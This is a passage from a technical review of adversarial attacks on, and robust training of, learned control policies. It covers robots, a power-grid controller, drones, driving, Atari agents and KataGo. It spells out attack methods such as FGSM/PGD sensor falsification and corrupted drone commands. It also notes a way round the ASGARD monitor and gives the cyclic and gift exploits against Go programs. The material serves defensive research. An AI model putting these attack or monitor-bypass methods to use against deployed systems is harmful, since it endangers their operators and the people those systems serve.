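1. Without an attack, the strong feature contradicts the weak ones on 5% of inputs, and on those the strong feature is wrong.
2. A classifier that is 99% accurate can make errors on only 1% of all inputs. It can therefore follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of these contradictory inputs.
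3. Under attack, the weak features point to the wrong label. The strong feature now contradicts them on 95% of inputs, and on those it is right.
4. These attacked inputs look exactly like the contradictory inputs in step 1, so the classifier again follows the strong feature on at most a fifth of them. That gives an accuracy of 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%.

On the remaining 5% of attacked inputs, all the features indicate the wrong label. A classifier could label these inputs correctly only by going against every feature, and it would then lose more accuracy on clean inputs than it gained on attacked ones.

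At 96% clean accuracy, the limit rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack. Giving up a few points of clean accuracy can therefore make a classifier much more robust, and more training data does not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

Tsipras and colleagues also observed a trade-off on real images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, training against pixel changes of up to 8 levels lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6% and raised accuracy under attack from zero to 41.9%. This result is consistent with the theorem but does not show that the same mechanism caused the entire drop in clean accuracy.

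### Where the theorem may not apply to a policy

The theorem applies only if the attacker can shift all the weak features together by at least 2η. If ε were 0.01 in the example, the average of the weak features would still be right 97.7% of the time. The strong feature must also be imperfect, because if p were 1, a classifier could use that feature alone and be both accurate and robust. A robot with a reliable sensor that the attacker cannot reach is in a similar position, and so is a Go program, because its opponent cannot falsify the board.

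The example also involves only one decision and no history. A robot receives many readings in a row, and memory can help it recognise false ones. The robot may have several acceptable actions, or time to correct a bad one, so a wrong choice may matter less than a wrong label.

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, study attackers whose false readings never change which action is best. Against such attackers, some policy earns the highest return both with and without an attack. The theorem's attacker does not meet this condition, because the attacked inputs look exactly like clean inputs with the other label. The attacker in the earlier gridworld does not meet it either, because it reported a neighbouring cell where a different move was right. Whether robustness must reduce ordinary performance therefore depends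 on which false readings the perturbation set contains.

### Lower clean performance

To measure how much robust training lowers ordinary performance, a developer trains an ordinary policy and a robust one with the same network and training budget, over several random seeds, and compares them without an attack. Li and colleagues did this with PPO on four simulated robots. Each cell in the table shows the return without an attack, then the lowest return under six kinds of attack, for the median of 17 training runs.

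| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3081 / 79 | 4662 / 336 | 5048 / −213 | 5381 / −3107 |
| Strongest attacker | 2101 / 1001 | 2095 / 1270 | 1412 / 1079 | 1709 / 1648 |
| SA-Reg penalty | 3518 / 1286 | 4875 / 997 | 4780 / 1443 | 5367 / 2355 |
| BARPO | 3684 / 1340 | 4732 / 2699 | 4837 / 3181 | 5024 / 2825 |

Training against the strongest attacker cut return in the absence of attacks by 32% to 72%. Li and colleagues attribute this loss to the way training searches for a good policy. The attacker lowers the scores of fragile policies far more than those of robust ones. A training algorithm that improves the policy in small steps may then have to pass through policies with very low scores to reach a better one, so it stops at a robust but poor policy. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, training got stuck this way from about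 a third of the starting policies.

Their method, BARPO, combines ordinary training with training against an attacker that changes the policy's action as much as possible, rather than one that minimises its return. BARPO's clean return was higher than ordinary training's on two robots and at most 7% lower on the others. It also did better under attack than training against the strongest attacker, although every test attack stayed within the ε used in training. Most of the loss in clean return in this experiment was therefore avoidable.

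Other recent losses in ordinary performance are small. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) retrained the vision part of OpenVLA, the robot-arm model from the earlier patch experiments, on attacked images. Without an attack, the failure rate rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points across four sets of tasks, with changes ranging from a 4.1-point fall to a 5.3-point rise. In other applications, some language-model agents become less useful after training against attacks, while a power-grid controller improved even without an attack.

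A better search or a larger network can reduce this drop in ordinary performance, but only a narrower perturbation set or better information for the policy can reduce a conflict like the one in the theorem.

### Over-cautious behaviour

The gesture network lost performance by making mistakes, but a robot can also lose it by moving slowly or avoiding difficult manoeuvres. Counting falls would miss this, so a developer also has to measure the robot's speed, how long it takes to finish a task and how closely it follows commands when nobody attacks it. The share of return lost to an attack can also mislead. In the table above, the Ant policy trained against the strongest attacker lost under 4% of its return when attacked, but even without an attack it earned less than a third of the ordinary return.

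One cause of worse ordinary performance is constant attack during training. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained walking policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, against an attacker that could disturb the robot's readings and movements. A policy trained under constant attack learned to be defensive all the time, and it did worse without disturbances than a policy trained with random ones.

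The researchers therefore gave the attacker a fixed penalty for every step on which it attacked. The attacker learned to leave the robot alone on flat ground and attack as it reached a staircase. Policies trained this way lost much less performance in undisturbed conditions as the permitted attacks grew. If the penalty is too high, attacks become so rare that the policy learns little from them.

On the physical robot, the policy trained with selective attacks climbed stairs in 85% of 20 attempts and crossed slopes in 90%, compared with 45% and 55% for the policy trained with random disturbances. The physical tests did not include a policy trained without disturbances, so they cannot show how much training for robustness reduced performance compared with ordinary training.

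Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, attribute over-caution and instability partly to attackers that only approximate the worst case and so leave blind spots. Their method works in part by training the policy on many simulated versions of a robot's physics and picking the more harmful versions more often. It outperformed earlier robust methods on physics the policy had not met in training.

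Training against better-targeted attacks can remove much of this caution, but some of it may be worth keeping. Taking the detour instead of the bridge is sensible if attacks are likely, but wasteful if they are very rare.

### Extra training data and compute

Each gradient step in the search for a perturbation adds roughly one forward and backward pass through the network, so a five-step search makes each update take about six times as much computation. Training a learned attacker requires additional simulated runs. In the 2022 robot experiments, the ordinary driving network went through its training data 20 times, while the networks with safety guarantees went through it 2,000 times. A fair comparison includes the data and computation each method needs to reach the same performance.

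Robust training may also need more data, according to earlier work that Tsipras and colleagues cite. But when data are scarce, perturbed copies of the training data can serve as extra examples. In their tests on handwritten digits, adversarial training improved accuracy on unperturbed images when there were few training images, and the benefit disappeared as the number grew.

Developers can use fewer simulated steps by reusing experience, as VALT does, or by starting from a policy that has already learned the task. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) first trains a policy on recorded data and then fine-tunes it while disturbing the robot's actuators. Increasing the disturbances on a fixed schedule reduced ordinary performance, but adjusting them to how well the policy was doing largely avoided that. Using a larger network to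 recover accuracy, as in the gesture task, shifts some of the extra computation to deployment, because the robot has to run that network for every decision.

### Unstable training

The policy and its attacker both change during training, so the policy can lose a skill it had learned or stop exploring. Average returns can hide these failures. More useful signs are the spread in results across random seeds, the share of failed runs and the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its actions are.

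The grid-robot policy that stopped exploring in Ahmed's early experiments had an entropy below 0.2, compared with about 1.6 for a policy that chooses evenly among five actions. Besides freezing the attacker, Ahmed let the policy practise the task before gradually adding a smoothness penalty. Ahmed also kept the saved version that performed best under attack, rather than the one that earned the highest reward without attacks.

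Ahmed then fine-tuned this policy with an extra term that rewards keeping the same preferred action when random noise changes the observation. Success in the worst attack setting rose from 59.2% to an average of 77.5%, with clean success at 95.0%. The policy kept exploring when the term's weight was 0.05, but its entropy collapsed at weights of 0.30 or more. A separate network trained with the same term on the finished policy's recorded runs had only 57.5% clean success, because it got into situations that the recordings did not cover.

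Disturbing actions during training can also make learning unstable and slow, as *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) reports. The paper's own method, which accounts for the worst action disturbance when improving the policy, reportedly did better than the alternatives with and without an attack. Training on recorded data may be more stable, because the data do not change as the policy does. *RobustVLA* (2025), which trains robot-arm models on simulated and real recordings, reports smooth losses throughout training.

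Repeated runs are still necessary to tell whether a method is stable or a single run was lucky. Ahmed's three fine-tuning runs reached 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2% in their worst attack settings. All three started from the same policy, so they do not show how much the earlier stages of training vary.

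## Atari, power grids, driving and drones: attacks that were not trained on

Almost every attack on the simulated robots above changed the same readings as the training attacks and stayed within the same ε. A real attacker has no reason to keep to that limit. Studies of a power grid, drones, driving and Atari games have tested policies on attacks that differ from those used in training, slightly for the power grid and a great deal for Atari.

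### Power grid: two attacks that follow the same gradient

Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained policies to keep voltages steady in a simulated local distribution network. Every hour, the policy reads the voltages and adjusts solar inverters, capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries. It loses reward when voltages deviate from their nominal value, when power is wasted and when it operates the equipment too often. The attacker can falsify each voltage reading by up to 0.1, where 1 is the nominal voltage. This is the full width of the permitted band, since the true voltages must stay between 0.95 and 1.05.

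The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the false readings ŝ from the true readings s in one step:

ŝ = s + ε × sign(∇J(s))

J is a score that rises as the policy becomes more likely to choose the action it rates worst. FGSM shifts each reading by the full ε in the direction that raises J, which is given by the sign of the gradient ∇J for that reading.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

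ŝₖ₊₁ = clip(ŝₖ + α × sign(∇J(ŝₖ)))

The clip function moves any reading more than ε from its true value back to the limit. Chung and Zhang used 20 steps of 0.0125 from a random starting point, enough to cross the whole allowed range. Recomputing the gradient at each step helps because the gradient at the true reading is reliable only close to that reading, and one large step can overshoot a more harmful reading nearby. FGSM pushed 92% of the readings to the limit and PGD only 44%, but PGD lowered the policy's estimate of its action's value twice as much.

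Training lasted 9,000 simulated days. Attacks began after the first 1,000 days and then occurred about half the time. The table covers 50 test days. A violation is one point in the network outside its voltage limits for one hour.

| Training | Test attack | Violations, attacked | Switches per hour, attacked | Return, attacked | Return, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | FGSM | 3000 | – | −23.34 | −7.11 |
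| Ordinary | PGD | 5437 | – | −19.96 | −7.11 |
| FGSM | FGSM | 0 | 7.58 | −9.43 | −6.88 |
| FGSM | PGD | 257 | 7.18 | −10.35 | −6.88 |
| PGD | FGSM | 0 | 8.69 | −9.16 | −6.73 |
| PGD | PGD | 0 | 6.24 | −8.49 | −6.73 |

The PGD-trained controller kept every voltage within limits under both attacks, but it operated its equipment about 40% more often under FGSM than under PGD. The FGSM-trained controller let some voltages go outside the limits under PGD, though it still had 95% fewer violations than the ordinary controller.

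This is a mild test of unseen attacks because FGSM and PGD follow the same gradient and change the same readings within the same ε. FGSM is roughly PGD with a single large step. The results favour training with PGD, the more thorough search, but they don't cover a broken sensor or an attacker who plans several hours ahead.

The ordinary controller also did worst without an attack, with 650 violations. Chung and Zhang suggest that attacks during training made the policy explore a wider range of conditions. However, the differences in clean return are small and the study trained only one controller of each kind, so luck may explain part of them.

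### Drones: corrupted commands

*ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) studies attacks that leave the policy's input unchanged. The attacker corrupts the drone's memory and overwrites the policy's commands before they reach the motors. The drone has four command channels: pitch moves it forwards or backwards, roll moves it sideways, thrust moves it up or down, and gain scales its overall speed.

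ASGARD replaces the drone's existing controller with a newly trained policy and adds a second network, the monitor, between the policy and the motors. Training has two phases:

1. A "teacher" encoder receives the drone's physical state along with information about the attack, such as which command the attacker has changed and by how much. It compresses this into 15 numbers. The policy learns to fly from these numbers, while the monitor learns to turn corrupted commands back into the ones the policy intended.
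2. A "student" encoder learns to produce the same 15 numbers from the drone's last 80 states and its own recent actions, because nobody will tell a real drone that it is under attack. A student monitor learns to copy the teacher's corrections.

The monitor processes every command, whether or not there is an attack. It sits where an output filter would, but it repairs commands instead of blocking them. It also depends on the encoder it was trained with, so a developer could not simply attach it to an existing controller.

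Salehi and Pattabiraman trained the system against attacks on one channel and tested it in simulation on the other three. They compared it with ARMOR, which also uses a teacher and a student but has no monitor. Each cell below gives the percentage of missions completed, then the percentage that ended in a crash.

| Trained on | Tested on | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Roll | 18 / 81 | 80 / 12 |
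| Pitch | Thrust | 50 / 10 | 60 / 6 |
| Pitch | Gain | 80 / 15 | 91 / 5 |
| Gain | Pitch | 16 / 82 | 44 / 10 |
| Gain | Roll | 14 / 86 | 81 / 18 |
| Gain | Thrust | 64 / 4 | 96 / 0 |

After training on pitch, ASGARD completed an average of 77% of missions and crashed in 7% to 8%, while ARMOR completed 49% and crashed in 35%. After training on gain, ASGARD completed 74% and ARMOR completed 31%.

The averages include some weak results. Under pitch attacks, ASGARD completed 95% of missions in the main experiment, which was not limited to one training channel, but only 44% when it had trained only on gain. Under thrust attacks, it completed 97% in the main experiment and 60% when it had trained only on pitch. In many of the failed missions, the drone did not crash but did not reach its destination in time.

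The defence may transfer partly because the monitor receives the same 15 numbers as the policy. In principle, it can use them to work out the intended command and ignore the corrupted one, whichever channel the attacker has changed. However, an attacker who overwrites commands after the monitor has corrected them would bypass it. Salehi and Pattabiraman say only that the monitor's position leaves less time for tampering.

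ARMOR is also a weak comparison because its designers built it to resist false sensor readings, although Salehi and Pattabiraman trained it on the same corrupted commands as ASGARD. The tests did not include earlier adversarial training methods designed for corrupted commands, so they cannot show whether ASGARD works better than those. The attacks added errors within set ranges, and no attacker searched for errors that the monitor would miss.

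Without attacks, ASGARD reached the same maximum reward as an ordinary policy. Under attack, its training levelled off within 2 million simulated steps, while ARMOR took about 10 million to reach a slightly lower reward.

### Driving: traffic from other attackers

In driving, the attacker can make other traffic behave dangerously without altering the readings or the commands. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduces ADV-0, which trains a driving policy against such an attacker in a simulator built on recorded traffic scenes. Earlier attackers mostly tried to cause collisions, but ADV-0's attacker tries to lower the policy's total return, so it also benefits from making the car stall at a junction or leave the road.

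For each scene, a network trained on ordinary traffic proposes several paths for another road user. The program estimates the driving policy's return for each path, Ĵ, by comparing the path with the car's own recent routes through the scene. It then picks path k with probability

P(k) ∝ exp(−Ĵₖ / τ)

The temperature τ works as in VALT, with low values favouring the most damaging paths. A value of 0.1 worked best. At very low values the attacker probably overwhelmed the policy early in training, and at 5.0 it rarely exposed a weakness.

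As the policy improves, fewer of the original paths still cause trouble, so ADV-0 also trains the path generator. Given a pair of proposed paths, the training makes the one with the lower estimated return more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from ordinary traffic.

The study tested policies from five training methods in five kinds of traffic. The table gives the percentage of runs with a crash, averaged over six reinforcement-learning algorithms with five random seeds each. No method in the table trained on SAGE, an attacker from earlier work.

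| Training | Recorded traffic | Heuristic attacker | CAT attacker | SAGE attacker | ADV-0 attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9 | 31.0 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 37.4 |
| Heuristic attacker | 20.1 | 27.9 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 33.1 |
| CAT attacker | 18.3 | 26.1 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 33.2 |
| ADV-0, fixed path generator | 16.7 | 23.9 | 29.9 | 27.0 | 31.7 |
| ADV-0, learning path generator | 15.9 | 21.7 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 28.9 |

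According to the paper, the rival methods often did well against the attackers they trained against and worse against others. The averages barely support this. Policies trained against CAT crashed less often under the heuristic attacker than policies trained against that attacker did. Policies trained against the heuristic attacker did marginally better under CAT than policies trained against CAT. Much of the variation in each row comes from some attackers being harder for every policy.

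The full version of ADV-0 had the lowest crash rate in every column. Under SAGE, its advantage over the fixed version is small and within the variation between seeds, so the choice of what to attack probably accounts for most of the gain there. The learning attacker made more difference in a direct test on return. Switching from the fixed attacker to the learning one lowered return by 4.9% for policies trained with the fixed version and by 2.5% for policies trained with the full version.

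Performance without attacks improved here too. In ordinary recorded traffic, policies trained only on such traffic crashed more often than any of the others. Recorded driving contains few emergencies, so training against attacks gives the policy experience it would otherwise lack.

The study also replayed rare, dangerous scenes from real driving logs. When the other traffic could react to the car, policies trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 74% for the heuristic method, 83% for CAT and 90% for training on recorded traffic alone. These scenes are a better test of transfer than another artificial attacker would be, but the results still come from a simulator, and a policy that has near misses in 63% of such scenes is not ready for use on real roads.

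The paper offers a theoretical reason to expect transfer, but the guarantee is very weak. If real traffic stays close enough to the ordinary traffic model, the return in real traffic is at least

return under attack − [√2 γ V_max / (1 − γ)] × √D

V_max is the policy's highest expected return from any state, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the attacker's paths differ from ordinary ones. When γ = 0.99 and D is only 0.01, the subtracted term is 14 times V_max, so the formula gives no useful guarantee.

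### Atari: brightness, blur and altered scenes

Atari policies take images of the game as input, and most research on their robustness limits how much an attacker can change each pixel. The defences work well within such limits. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), policies defended with smoothness penalties kept the maximum score of 21 in *Pong* under pixel-noise attacks.

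Pictures can also change in ways that pixel noise does not represent. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) compared ordinary policies with policies trained using SA-DDQN, a version of the SA-Reg penalty for Atari. The SA-DDQN training covered changes of up to one brightness level out of 255 in each pixel. For both kinds of policy, Korkmaz searched for the smallest change that altered the chosen action. These changes were mostly fine-grained noise for the ordinary policies, but for the SA-DDQN policies they contained more low spatial frequencies, meaning gradual changes across larger areas of the picture.

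Korkmaz also blacked out one pixel at a time and measured how much worse the policy's chosen action became by the policy's own estimates. Training against attacks had removed some sensitive spots and created others. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary policy was most sensitive in the part of the picture where the game is played. The policy trained against attacks was sensitive to a regular grid of pixels, many with no obvious connection to the game.

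A later study, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023), tested changes that require no knowledge of the policy, such as slightly brightening the whole picture or rotating it by a degree or two. Changing brightness and contrast replaces each pixel value s with αs + β. Raising β to between 3.1 and 20 made the trained policy collapse but hardly affected the ordinary one. Even the smallest of these shifts is three times larger than the changes in SA-DDQN's training, so the test differs from the training in size as well as in kind. But size cannot fully explain the collapse, because the ordinary policy coped with the same shifts without any robustness training.

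At stronger settings, nearly every policy's score collapsed. The table shows the share of the possible score that each policy lost, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (the lowest possible score). RADIAL is the penalty described earlier that uses pessimistic action probabilities.

| Game and change | Ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BankHeist*, brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 |
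| *BankHeist*, rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| *BankHeist*, blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 |
| *Pong*, brightness and contrast | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| *Pong*, rotation | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| *Pong*, blur | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |

Blur in *BankHeist* is an exception, since SA-DDQN lost almost nothing while the other two policies collapsed. This fits Korkmaz's explanation that each kind of change affects different spatial frequencies. Blur mainly removes fine detail, and a policy trained to resist fine noise may rely on such detail less. But RADIAL also trains against pixel noise, and that did not help it in this game. Overall, robustness to pixel noise did not reliably transfer to other changes, and it sometimes made them more harmful. The table supports this conclusion rather than the paper's broader claim that trained policies are less robust than ordinary ones.

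A person can still play the game after changes in brightness, blurring or small rotations. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack called SHIFT that instead changes what the picture shows. It uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to redraw the scene so that it looks realistic but leads the policy to a bad action. For example, it can erase a pedestrian from a crossing in a driving simulator.

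The next table gives average scores under the version of SHIFT that stays close to the true history of the game. Without an attack, the ordinary policy scores 21 in *Pong* and 34.1 in *Freeway*. DMBP uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the true picture from recent ones and leaves the policy unchanged.

| Defence | *Pong*, every step attacked | *Pong*, a quarter of steps | *Freeway*, every step attacked | *Freeway*, a quarter of steps |
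|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −21.0 | −20.8 | 1.2 | 19.6 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 27.6 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 26.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −9.8 | 22.0 | 31.0 |

In *Pong*, the trained policies lost as badly as the undefended one. In *Freeway*, they kept more than half of the ordinary score, perhaps because a car only knocks the chicken back, so a policy that mostly keeps moving forward still earns points.

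SHIFT and Korkmaz's changes expose different problems. A slightly brighter picture still contains the information needed to act correctly, so a failure points to a fault in the policy. When the attacker erases the pedestrian, a policy that uses only the current picture has no basis for braking. Memory might help, since objects rarely vanish between frames, and so might a separate sensor. Sun and colleagues also assume a powerful attacker, who knows the policy and its defences and can replace its images in real time.

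Research on new defences often leaves out such attacks. In November 2026, Venkatesh and colleagues tested their pessimistic action rule only on perturbations within ε, and they say their results do not apply to attacks that change an image's meaning.

### Gradient attacks that fail for the wrong reason

A policy can also seem robust because the attack used to test it is bad at finding inputs that fool it. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network receives a picture, picks a label as its action and gets a reward of 1 if the label is right. During training, it picks a label at random half the time. They compared this with ordinary supervised training, which gives the network the correct label, and tried each method with and without adversarial training.

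The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that a small network labelled correctly. APGD is a stronger version of PGD that adapts its step size. Square changes random square patches and uses only the network's outputs. Transferred attacks are perturbations the researchers computed on a separate network trained with ordinary supervised learning. The attacks limit perturbations in different ways, so figures can be compared within a column but not across a row.

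| Training | No attack | PGD | APGD | Square | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 90.7 | 5.0 | 15.4 | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| Supervised, adversarial | 90.1 | 5.0 | 24.9 | 19.6 | 9.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.5 | 55.8 | 16.7 | 12.0 | 8.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, adversarial | 87.6 | 48.6 | 36.3 | 32.4 | 30.9 |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under PGD from 5% to 56%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared under the other attacks. The harmful perturbations still existed, but PGD could not find them. During an attack on the supervised network, successive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the network trained by reinforcement learning, the figure was about −0.2, so each step partly undid the one before. Its gradients were also about a sixth as large.

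Researchers often call this gradient masking, and it can make a developer choose the wrong model. Reinforcement learning with adversarial training did far better than plain reinforcement learning under every attack in the table except PGD, where plain reinforcement learning looked more robust. The adversarially trained reinforcement-learning network was also more robust than the supervised network with the same adversarial training, but that advantage required 2,000 passes through the data instead of 100.

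These classifiers make one decision per picture, so the result may not apply to policies that make many decisions in a row. Reinforcement learning does not always protect against PGD, since PGD caused thousands of voltage violations in Chung and Zhang's ordinary controller.

The power-grid results suggest that the PGD attack may have searched poorly. The PGD-trained controller's return fell to −9.16 under FGSM but only to −8.49 under PGD. A good 20-step search should do at least as much damage as a single step, because it can reach every reading that FGSM can. Gradient masking is one possible explanation. Another is that both attacks target the policy's own estimate of an action's value at each hour, which need not match the return over a whole day. The zero violations under PGD therefore do not rule out a more harmful set of readings within the same limits.

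A sound test therefore includes attacks that do not depend on the defended policy's gradients. A developer can compute perturbations on an ordinary policy and try them on the defended one, or search at random using only the policy's outputs. The learned attackers used on the simulated robots need only the rewards from repeated runs, and researchers have also trained new attackers against defended Go programs. Such searches take more computation than a few gradient steps and must be restarted for each policy.

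## Go programs trained against known exploits

In Go, both players see the whole board, and an attacker can change what a policy observes only by placing stones. The perturbed input is therefore a board position that the attacker has steered the game towards. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that used such positions to win nearly every game against KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by training the program on positions from the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others by training new attackers against each.

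### The cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it, so much of the skill is judging early which groups are safe.

KataGo learns by playing against copies of itself (self-play). Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses the network to search possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. The December 2023 version needs only about 64 visits per move to outplay the best humans.

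Wang and colleagues trained their attacker in much the same way, but against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies. It could query that network on any position but had no access to the weights or gradients. Because a new player would lose every game against the full program, training began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones with more search.

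The resulting attack usually goes like this:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere.
5. The attacker fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures all of it, which decides the game.

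For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and 72% at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker loses to amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by playing well. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned the method from the game records. Playing without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

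### A filter that closed an earlier exploit

The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained used a simpler exploit. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games and was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The researchers stopped the attack with an action filter, a hand-written rule that prevents KataGo from passing until a pass can no longer affect the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. The filter only slightly weakened KataGo's ordinary play. At 2,048 visits, the filtered program won 461 of 1,000 games against the unfiltered one.

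Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the filtered program, which produced the cyclic attack. The filter had completely blocked one exploit without affecting the other. A similar rule for rings would be harder to write, because it would have to determine whether a ring was in danger and which move would save it. Tseng and colleagues did not test such a rule, and all three of their defences change the network.

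### Why Go should favour the defender

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because they expected robustness to be easier to achieve there than in most other settings. Go programs play much better than humans, so they have skill to spare. An attacker has only a limited set of legal moves each turn, whereas someone writing a malicious email can write anything. The cyclic attack was also a clear first target for a defence, since people can learn to recognise it and explain to a novice how to avoid it.

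Go also has no built-in conflict between playing well in ordinary games and resisting attacks. The theorem by Tsipras and colleagues does not apply, because an opponent cannot falsify the board. The best move in a position is the same whether or not an attacker set it up, so a perfect player would be both the strongest and the hardest to exploit. A real network has limited capacity and training time, so learning to resist attacks can still make it somewhat weaker in ordinary games.

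### Three ways to measure robustness

A limit ε on sensor readings has no obvious equivalent in Go, so Tseng and colleagues define robustness in three other ways.

Human robustness means that the program never loses through a blunder that a person would avoid. In the hypothetical test for this, an all-knowing observer can hand control to a person of ordinary skill at any point in the game. The program is not human-robust if that person would consistently and deliberately get a much better result without hindsight. The observer picks the moment because a person could not be expected to predict where a superhuman program will fail.

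Training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games while using no more compute per move than the program it attacks. An experiment can only set an upper limit on this figure, because an attack that needs less training may exist. If an attacker trained with 6% of the program's training compute wins 91% of games, the program's robustness to a 91% loss rate is at most 6% of its training compute. For a 50% loss rate, robustness is at most 100%, since an attacker could use the same amount of compute to train an equally strong player.

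Inference-compute robustness describes how quickly extra search helps the program beat an attacker. Tseng and colleagues use games between the program and a copy of itself as a baseline. If the program needs more extra search to beat an attacker than to beat its copy, it is poor at correcting the mistakes the attacker causes.

### KataGo's training on attack positions

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. KataGo played both sides from there, so it learned how such positions turn out without playing against the attacker. Wu later added ring positions that other players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

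This training stopped the original attacker, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo was limited to 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the newer networks, using the equivalent of about 1,155 days on one V100 graphics processor. The retrained attacker, still capturing rings of stones, won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of a small sample at 100,000.

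Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 network, which had received over three times as much of this training. They started one attacker from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack, to encourage it to find a different method. Trained with about 6% as much compute as KataGo, it won 91% of games at 512 visits with a new method, the gift attack. KataGo places a stone that lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but the rules forbid this because it would recreate an earlier board position. A group of the attacker's stones that had looked dead then survives, and KataGo loses the game. The blunder is odd because the network's input marks moves that this rule forbids, and the gift would not help KataGo even without the rule.

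Another cyclic attacker won 65% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate had dropped to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all of about 200 games at 512 visits. But Tseng and colleagues took the attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 293 GPU-days against the May 2024 network. It learned to build larger, oblong rings and won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits. Including all the training it had inherited, the attacker had used about 9% as much compute as KataGo.

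Training on positions from an attack therefore worked quickly and well against that attack. But KataGo had not learned to handle rings in general, even after more than a year of training on ring positions.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method depends on people to find attacks and write down positions. Tseng and colleagues automated the process by alternating between an attacker and a defender. They started with a 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker, then repeated these steps nine times:

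1. Freeze the attacker and train KataGo until its win rate stops improving. It plays 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself.
2. Freeze the new KataGo and train the attacker until it wins most games at a chosen level of search or reaches its compute limit.

Unlike in ATLA, each side trains for a long time before the other responds. The self-play games are meant to preserve ordinary skill. In preliminary tests, networks often became much weaker when self-play supplied 80% or less of the training data, and learned to beat the attacker more slowly when self-play supplied 95% or more.

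Each new version of KataGo soon won over 95% of games against the attacker it was training with, provided it could search. It also beat the attackers from earlier rounds, probably because the training data still included games against them. Its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though every attacker was a poor Go player that relied on one exploit.

The final network was still vulnerable. The attacker trained against it in the last round won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained a new attacker that had never played the networks from the first eight rounds. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the compute used to train the final network and that network's attackers. It used another kind of ring, with joints that normally connect stones safely. At the critical moment, KataGo protects one of these joints instead of capturing one of several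 exposed stones, and the attacker captures the whole ring.

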